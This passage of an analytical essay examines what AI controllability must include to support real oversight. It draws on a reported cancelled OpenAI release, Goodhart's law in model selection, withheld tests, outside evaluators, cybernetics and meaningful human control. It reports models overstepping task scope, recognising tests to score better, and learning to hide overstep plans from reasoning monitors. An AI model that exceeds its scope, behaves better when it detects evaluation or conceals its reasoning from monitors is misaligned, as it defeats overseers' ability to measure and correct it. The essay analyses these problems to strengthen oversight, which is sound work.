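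Cancelling a release can also reduce what the public learns. OpenAI publishes its safety reports alongside launches, so the public has a long document about GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed, but only an interview and some short statements about GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the more interesting model for an overseer because it failed.

### Why the case supports both readings

The decision fits the governance reading well, because a measurement of controllability led someone with authority to act against the company's short-term commercial interest. OpenAI tested whether the model would respect the limits people set for it, the model did badly, and the company gave up a launch planned for the following weeks. It announced this one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products.

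According to the Journal's story, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for additional reinforcement learning and to create later GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of them. The rewards in reinforcement learning come from graders, which are usually other programs. If the graders reward staying within scope, the property that stopped this release becomes an optimisation target for the next one.

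OpenAI had already tested for very similar behaviour. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Less than four weeks later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it overstepped. Either the later tests covered situations that the earlier one did not, or the improvement did not carry over to the next round of training.

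A result of 0% also leaves more room for failure than it seems to. If a test had 200 cases, a model that oversteps 1.5% of the time would still get a perfect score on about one attempt in twenty:

$$0.985^{200} \approx 0.049$$

Across a million tasks, 1.5% would be 15,000 oversteps.

Jain's description of the problem sounds like performance tuning. She told the Journal that staying within scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A model that asked permission before every step would never exceed its scope, but nobody would want to use it, so the engineers have to find an acceptable balance. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. On that description,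 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra much as a manufacturer would hold back a product that failed inspection.

Developers who build on the model can also change how readily it acts without asking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. It should stop to ask only if the scope changes considerably, something blocks it or the user has to decide, and it should check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. The advice is sensible, but a scope score obtained with one set of instructions may not hold for a customer whose instructions give the model more freedom.

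The two readings conflict only if training towards the score makes it predict the model's behaviour less well. This can happen in several ways, the simplest of which requires no change in the model.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now use Goodhart's law to mean that any measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school that must raise its exam results may teach pupils to pass the exam and neglect the subject.

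Selection alone can produce the effect. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, saved from different training runs, and each of them truly stays within scope 95% of the time. The developer tests every version on 200 tasks and keeps the one with the best score. Luck moves each score by a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 20 results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

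$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.0154, \qquad 0.95 + 1.87 \times 0.0154 \approx 0.979$$

The winner therefore scores about 98% (an exact calculation gives 97.6%, because the scores do not quite follow a bell curve). On a new set of tasks, its expected score returns to 95%, since it was never better than the others.

Now add a release condition of 97%. The table assumes that the versions' failures are independent:

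| | One version, chosen before testing | Best of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the first test | 95% | About 98% |
| Chance of reaching 97% on the first test | 12% | 93% |
| Expected score on a fresh test | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of reaching 97% on a fresh test | 12% | 12% |

The condition works fairly well against a developer who submits one model, but hardly at all against one who tries 20 and submits the best. Choosing the best of 20 inflates the score even if nobody cheats, since an engineer is doing the job properly by picking the most promising version for release.

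A longer test would solve this problem. With 2,000 tasks, the best of the 20 versions would score about 96%, and almost none would reach 97% by luck. But a longer test does not help if training has changed the model's behaviour only on the test. If graders reward a model for asking permission, it may learn to ask about trivial matters and still fail to ask about important ones. The score then lacks construct validity, because it no longer measures whether the model respects the user's limits.

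### Withheld tests

The usual remedy for selection is a withheld test. The developer tunes and chooses a model using one set of tasks, and someone else checks the result on tasks the developer has never seen. In the example, this cuts the chance that an inadequate model passes from 93% to about 12%, but only if the developer gets one attempt. If the developer could submit all 20 versions, the chance of getting one through would again be 93%. The developer also learns a little about the hidden tasks from each result, so whoever runs the test has to limit the attempts and occasionally replace the tasks.

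A withheld test is much less useful if the model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model always stays within scope when it recognises a test and does so 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of the test tasks, its score is

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 90\% = 96\%$$

while its users get 90%. New tasks will not close the gap if they look just as artificial as the old ones. The worry is realistic, because the system card that thezvi quotes reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Similar alignment scores for the two models could therefore hide a decline. They could also be accurate, since a model that notices a test need not behave any differently in it.

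On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, the guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. This would work as long as nobody trains the model to meet the threshold. If engineers rewarded the model for showing fewer signs of awareness, it might still recognise tests but stop mentioning them.

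### Hiding the reasoning from the graders

OpenAI's guidelines address the same danger in the reasoning that current models write out before they act. A monitor (a person or another program) can read this reasoning for signs that a model is about to overstep. The guidelines say that automated graders should not see it during reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose a model exceeds its scope 50 times in 1,000 training runs, and its reasoning mentions the plan in 40 of these cases. If a grader lowers the reward whenever it finds such a plan in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not overstepping, or by overstepping without writing the plan down. If it learns the latter, the mentions might fall from 40 to 5 while the oversteps stay at 50. Judging by the monitor's figures, the problem would seem to have almost disappeared, but the monitor would be missing 35 more cases than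 before.

If the grader is shown only the model's actions, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, and the monitor still has an independent source of evidence. This is probably the most useful idea for oversight in the guidelines, because people can check what the model is doing using a measure that isn't used to improve its score. The drawback is that the developer can't train on the reasoning, which would otherwise be convenient.

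The separation can still fail. Developers may choose a training run because it produces fewer alarming passages, which reintroduces selection. Training on actions may also unintentionally change how a model reasons. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not set a standard of evidence for releasing a model to the public.

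Some controls depend much less on what the model has learned. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes a "Control Room" that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the computers that run the models, so research projects do not each need their own off switch. Training a model to score well on scope tests would not make the Control Room less reliable, but it might still be too slow to stop an agent that takes several actions a second.

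### Outside evaluators

All the separations described so far could exist inside one company, where the people who guard the withheld test and the people who want to pass it have the same employer. Sawaf's objection to xAI, that the same party was both judge and judged, would then apply to OpenAI too.

Later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study or test AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to secretly work against their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would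 reveal it.

This is much more than evaluators usually get from a finished model, and it helps address the problem of Goodhart's law. With the training records, they can count the versions and tell whether the final score belongs to a single version or the best of 20, which they cannot know from the score alone. They can also check the claim that graders did not see the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

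Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The agreements also concern assessment, and nothing in the terms that thezvi quotes lets an evaluator block a release. The evaluators can observe OpenAI's conduct and ask about it, but any consequences must come from OpenAI or from readers of the reports who have some power over it.

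Under the rule about conversations, the evaluators depend partly on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers believe they lost their jobs for advocating safety. OpenAI denies this in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even one OpenAI invited.

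### Voluntary conditions, the accord and audit laws

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back voluntarily. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its framework's requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not increase. A voluntary condition is therefore weakest under intense competition, when people most need it to hold.

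*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, which developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The company suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, and it wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. It cited the cost of pausing its own training in September as a reason for common rules.

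Goodhart's law works in the opposite direction here, because a developer has a reason to look less capable than it is once crossing a threshold brings new duties. Perplexity would make this fairly easy, since it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist concedes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code and cannot be verified by outsiders. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

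The White House accord of 29 September goes a little further, because OpenAI and five other companies made their commitments to a government. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators fulfil its commitments under the accord, so the accord may already have had some effect. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval, rather than a legal penalty.

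Illinois' audit law differs because a company cannot opt out when an audit becomes inconvenient. But how much an audit law adds depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, a company whose policy has no threshold for exceeding scope could release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra and still pass. The audit might even discourage the company from adding such a threshold, since the auditor could then find that the company had violated it. An audit after release would also be too late to prevent the first harm, though it could lead to changes in the next model.

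Laws can make a company's promises easier to check, even without an audit. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on transparency in frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An auditor or regulator can compare such a public document with what the company does. The document would be more useful if it also stated the scope score a model needs, the number of versions the developer may test and who holds the tasks.

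A court could impose a release condition on OpenAI. According to thezvi's post on the cancellation, Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would take the decision away from OpenAI, but the third party would still need a test for the guardrails. If OpenAI knew the test's tasks in advance and could try as many versions as it liked, the court's condition would be no harder to meet than the company's own.

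## What controllability needs in order to support oversight

Whether a company or a court imposes a release condition, its effect depends on who writes the test, who sees the results and what happens if the model fails. The seven cases differ widely on these points:

| Case | Who controls | Who chose the goal | What overseers can observe | Does intervention come in time? | Is the measure independent of training? | What follows from failure |
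|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | An authorised person or another external agent | Left open | The states that designers define | Testers can check | Depends on the tester | Left to the organisation |
| Formal test (Cheng and colleagues) | Whoever writes the prompts | The tester | Output only | Five turns, no deadline | Yes, until someone trains for it | A negative verdict |
| User test (Vafa and colleagues) | The user | The tester | Output only | Five attempts, no deadline | Yes for prompts, no for the trained method | A dissatisfied user |
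| Activation steering | Whoever can reach the activations | The engineer who picks the examples | Activations and output, with access | During each answer | Often not, since engineers tune strength on a similar score | The engineer tries another setting |
| EU AI Act | Overseers at the deployer | Provider and deployer, within legal limits | Whatever the provider's tools show | Providers must design for it, but agents may be too fast | Unclear, as the standard is a draft | Suspension, reports to authorities and penalties, once the duties apply |
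| Grok | xAI | xAI | Public replies and part of the prompt | Hours late in July 2025 | No published measure | xAI investigates itself |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | A few statements and an interview | Yes, before public release | Unclear | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Good measurement and real consequences rarely occur together. The formal test and the user test are quite precise, but nobody has to act on a poor result. The AI Act attaches consequences to failure but has no settled test yet. OpenAI acted on a measurement that it has not published.

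The seven cases were hand-picked, so they are not a representative sample. They can show what goes wrong when a requirement is missing, but not how well oversight works when all the requirements are met, because none of the cases meets them all.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn of losing control of AI often don't say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because no player can win it reliably.

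They call whoever sets the goal an entity, which may be a person, a company or even a research community. They call the means of reaching the goal a system. An entity is close to what ISO/IEC call a controller, but a system can include much more than the AI. The benefits agency's system would include the software, the clerks and the way the agency makes payments.

On this account, control has four requirements. The first is that the entity can set goals and replace them when they fail or no longer make sense. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below. The agency's ideal might be that nobody sleeps rough. Its strategic goal might be to house people quickly, its tactical goal to decide every application within a week, and its operational goal to have the model score today's applications. If hasty decisions leave families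 homeless, the agency has to change the one-week target, because tuning the model to score applications faster would make things worse.

The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each round of sensing should detect the effects of the last intervention, and deciding well requires enough information about the surroundings to predict what an intervention will do. PID steering apparently lacks the sensing step once a user starts typing.

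The third requirement is enough variety of response to handle whatever the environment produces. A heating system, for example, must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and its thermostat must take readings often enough to use that power when it is needed. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. If a clerk has an override button but her manager punishes her for using it, the button adds to the agency's intrinsic variety but not to its effective variety.

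Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, but only where the two overlap. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, not necessarily to want to learn the guitar. If xAI's account is right, this requirement failed in February 2025, when an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. However, rules that enforce this alignment usually also limit how the parts can respond. If a director had to approve every override, clerks would rarely depart from the agency's policy, but they would also be too slow to correct many errors.

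The definition makes control relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write $f(g, s) = \text{yes}$ when goal $g$ is plausible and system $s$ can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal if it has at least one such system available. OpenAI was in control of whether GPT-6.1 Astra reached the public, because it could withhold the model, but not of whether the model stayed within the scope of its tasks. A company that claims control should therefore specify what it controls.

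A steering score covers only a small part of this, because it measures how reliably a steering method reached a given goal under test conditions. The four requirements also include the power to change the goal and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong and to respond to situations the test did not include.

But none of the four requires the entity to have any right to set the goal, so an intruder could meet them as well as a court could. Chin and colleagues come closest to the question of legitimacy when they write that a democratic society needs reasonably frequent elections and a way to remove leaders early. They treat both as part of a society's variety, meaning its capacity to correct its own mistakes, but that is only one reason to value elections.

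### How much variety an overseer needs

The idea of requisite variety comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explains it with a game. One player picks a row. The other sees the choice, picks a column and wins if the cell contains an *a*:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
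| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

The second player can always win by answering row 1 with column Y, row 2 with X and row 3 with Z. Without column Z, row 3 gives only *b* or *c*, and the second player can no longer be sure of winning. With only column X, the first player alone decides the result.

The rows stand for disturbances and the columns for responses. No column contains the same letter twice, so two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome unless the response changes too. Under that condition, the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

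$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

The law of requisite variety implies, for example, that an overseer with three possible responses to nine kinds of fault will get at least three different outcomes. If the overseer can accept only one of them, at least two are failures.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, because something may absorb part of the disturbance before the controller responds. People often take the law to mean that the controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons can only vary how often it moves at random, yet it copes with quite a complicated environment.

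An off switch is another exception. In Ashby's table it would be a column with "stopped" in every row, so a single response would deal with every fault, provided that "stopped" is an acceptable outcome. Whether oversight needs more than an off switch depends largely on that condition. An official who only wants a dangerous model stopped needs one reliable response, but one who wants some users cut off and the rest served needs a more precise response, which Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

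Ashby then adds a controller who chooses the winning letter, and the second player must obey. Since the second player can produce any of the three letters whatever the row, the controller has complete control over the outcome. A good steering method has the same role as the second player, so the better it works, the more power it gives to whoever sets the target.

The law of requisite variety also limits what an overseer can do alone. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby puts Hitler's power to regulate Germany at "just 1 man-power", though he adds that this has yet to be tested. A regulator with three staff has a similar problem, however many orders it can legally give.

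### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and say it still has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on hardly controls the weapon. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

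Tracking means that a system responds to the human moral reasons and facts that are relevant in the circumstances, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with control in engineering, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine. A driver's causal link to a car can work well even if the car does not respond to one of her reasons for braking.

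Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no mistakes on new pictures, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can therefore score highly and still fail at tracking, and a tester has to change the circumstances to detect the failure.

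Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to choose responsibly when the accident happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

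Responsibility can easily be lost when different people meet different halves of this requirement. Suppose the engineers who built the benefits system know that it misreads irregular incomes, but think the agency is responsible for the decisions. The agency's director accepts that responsibility, but believes the system reads incomes well. Neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just somebody to blame afterwards. That person could be a designer, whereas Sterz and colleagues' four conditions concern the person overseeing the system.

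Tracking adds to a steering score a test of how the system would behave if circumstances changed, and tracing adds a responsible person, but neither establishes legitimate authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, and accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly responsible, so both conditions are met. Similarly, if Grok had followed Musk's wishes exactly, and he had understood its effects and accepted the blame, the public would have had no more say over it than before.

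The conditions are also hard to apply. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. A housing agency might have one flat and two applicants, a family in a damp room and a disabled man on the fourth floor, with no overall reason to prefer either. If a system picks the family, it has not ignored any reason, but something other than those reasons has decided the case, perhaps a default that an engineer chose. Kozlovski also notes that the theory is intentionally vague about how much understanding tracing requires. Many people could meet this requirement for a large language model if it only means knowing how the model usually behaves, but perhaps nobody could if it means having expert knowledge of the model's inner logic.

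A review of the health literature, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although tracing and tracking both came up often. Liu and Xu, who address authority more directly, hold that people must define an AI system's central aims, and that society, not programmers alone, should agree on whom a self-driving car protects in a crash. This seems right, but reaching such an agreement requires a procedure that the losing side will accept.

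### Conditions that separate oversight from tuning

Performance tuning needs a target, a readout and some way of adjusting the system. The cases suggest that controllability needs five further things to support oversight that aims to prevent harm:

- Someone other than the people doing the tuning can set or change the limit. Nobody outside xAI could do this for Grok.
- That person or body can see individual failures and what changed before them. An average score can hide them, as it might with the formal chatbot and its angry customers.
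- The available responses come soon enough and are precise enough. A late alarm was enough to defeat control of the infusion pump.
- The overseer relies on a measure that developers have not used for training or selection. Otherwise Goodhart's law applies.
- Failure obliges somebody to act, and the developer cannot waive the obligation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have released it.

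The second and third conditions depend largely on how engineers build the system, while the other three mostly concern relations between people. Sawaf would probably want the first condition to require complete separation between developer and judge, but the cases support only the weaker claim that the developer should not make the final decision on the limit.

Oversight after the event does not need timely intervention. An arrangement that meets all five conditions may stop meeting them when people use the system differently. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the car starts taking children to school, because they cannot drive.

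### One technique used twice

We can test the conditions with an invented example that keeps the technology fixed. Suppose a bank's chatbot sometimes promises customers investment returns that nobody can guarantee. An engineer builds a steering vector to suppress these promises, tries ten strengths and settles on 1.5. At that strength, only 1% of answers contain such a promise.

In the first use, the bank advertises a benchmark score of 99%. A month later, the sales department complains that the chatbot sounds timid. The engineer lowers the strength to 1.0, and the share of answers with a false promise rises to 4%. The bank still advertises 99%, and nobody outside it can tell that the setting has changed. The bank was tuning performance both times, first for accuracy and then for sales.

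In the second use, a financial regulator sets a binding limit: no more than 2% of the chatbot's answers may contain a false promise. Each week the regulator sends the chatbot 500 questions that the bank has not seen, and it can read the answers and the log of steering strengths. If 11 or more answers contain a false promise, the bank must restore the last approved setting within an hour. The engineer uses the same vector at the same layer as in the first use, and the model behaves exactly the same way.

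Now the sales department's change is likely to come to light. The expected number of failures in a weekly test is

$$500 \times 0.04 = 20$$

and the chance of finding at least 11 is about 99%. At the original setting, the expected number is 5 and the chance of a false alarm is just over 1%. The regulator can change the limit, see what went wrong and compel a specific correction, so the second use meets the conditions fairly well. The weak point is time, since false promises may continue for up to a week before the next test. That might be tolerable if the bank can compensate its customers, but it would be useless for an infusion pump.

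In the second use, the engineer would still tune the vector, but towards the regulator's limit, and that is acceptable. Tuning and oversight can use the same steering method at the same strength. They differ in who can change the limit, who checks the result and who has to act on it.

The five conditions distinguish oversight from performance tuning, but not legitimate oversight from censorship. Suppose a ministry takes the regulator's place in the example and forbids the chatbot to criticise the government. The ministry could set a limit, write its own secret test, read the log and compel a correction, and it would meet all five conditions. To be legitimate, oversight also requires that the authority have a lawful mandate and that the people subject to the limit have a way to challenge it. Even then, they might not accept the limit, which is Abiri's point about legitimacy.

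### Objections to the conditions

Someone who holds the target reading could say that the bank example refutes the conditions as an account of controllability. On this view, the chatbot must be equally controllable in both uses, because the model is identical and only the institution around it differs. It would then be clearer to keep "controllability" for the technical property and call the rest regulation.

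Much of this is right. Nobody could find the regulator's powers by inspecting the chatbot, and a developer can't give its model an independent overseer by training it differently. But oversight also has technical requirements. The regulator needs a log it can trust, a setting the bank can restore, and a way to send questions that look like ordinary ones. A chatbot without these might be very steerable for the bank but still useless to the regulator. It therefore makes sense to ask who can control a system and for what purpose, as Chin and colleagues do.

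Another way to meet the objection is to define the system more broadly. According to Kozlovski, the theory of meaningful human control treats the social and technical surroundings as part of the system, so a self-driving car's system includes traffic law. The bank's system would then include the regulator, and its controllability would differ between the two uses. A developer could then no longer certify its model as controllable without knowing where people will use it, though that may not be a bad thing.

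Someone who holds the governance reading could object that the conditions are too demanding. None of the seven cases meets all five, and even the FDA, Sawaf's model, is only partly independent of the companies it regulates. If only perfect oversight counts, a flawed inspection looks no better than none, and companies have little reason to improve. Chin and colleagues argue that absolute control is impossible anyway, and a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without controlling every sheep.

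The conditions work better as matters of degree, and an overseer can measure some of them roughly. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the bank's staff check conversations that contain 90% of the false promises, notice 60% of those and correct 80% of the ones they notice:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.432$$

Staff correct about 43% of the false promises. This is much better for the affected customers than no correction, but more than half remain uncorrected. Staff could raise the figure most easily by noticing more false promises, since detection is the lowest of the three rates.

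Manheim and Homewood accept that some systems, such as a text adventure game, arguably need no oversight. They also hold that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, so developers must argue that their methods are good enough for the risk, in documents that are public or open to outside review. Without this, they say, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is real or just for show.

Treating the conditions as matters of degree gives companies some room to exaggerate. A developer could point to an excellent detection rate and say little about what happens next. Multiplying the conditions helps guard against this, because a zero for any of them makes the result zero. If the bank's staff notice every false promise but nobody has to correct them, the customers are no better off.
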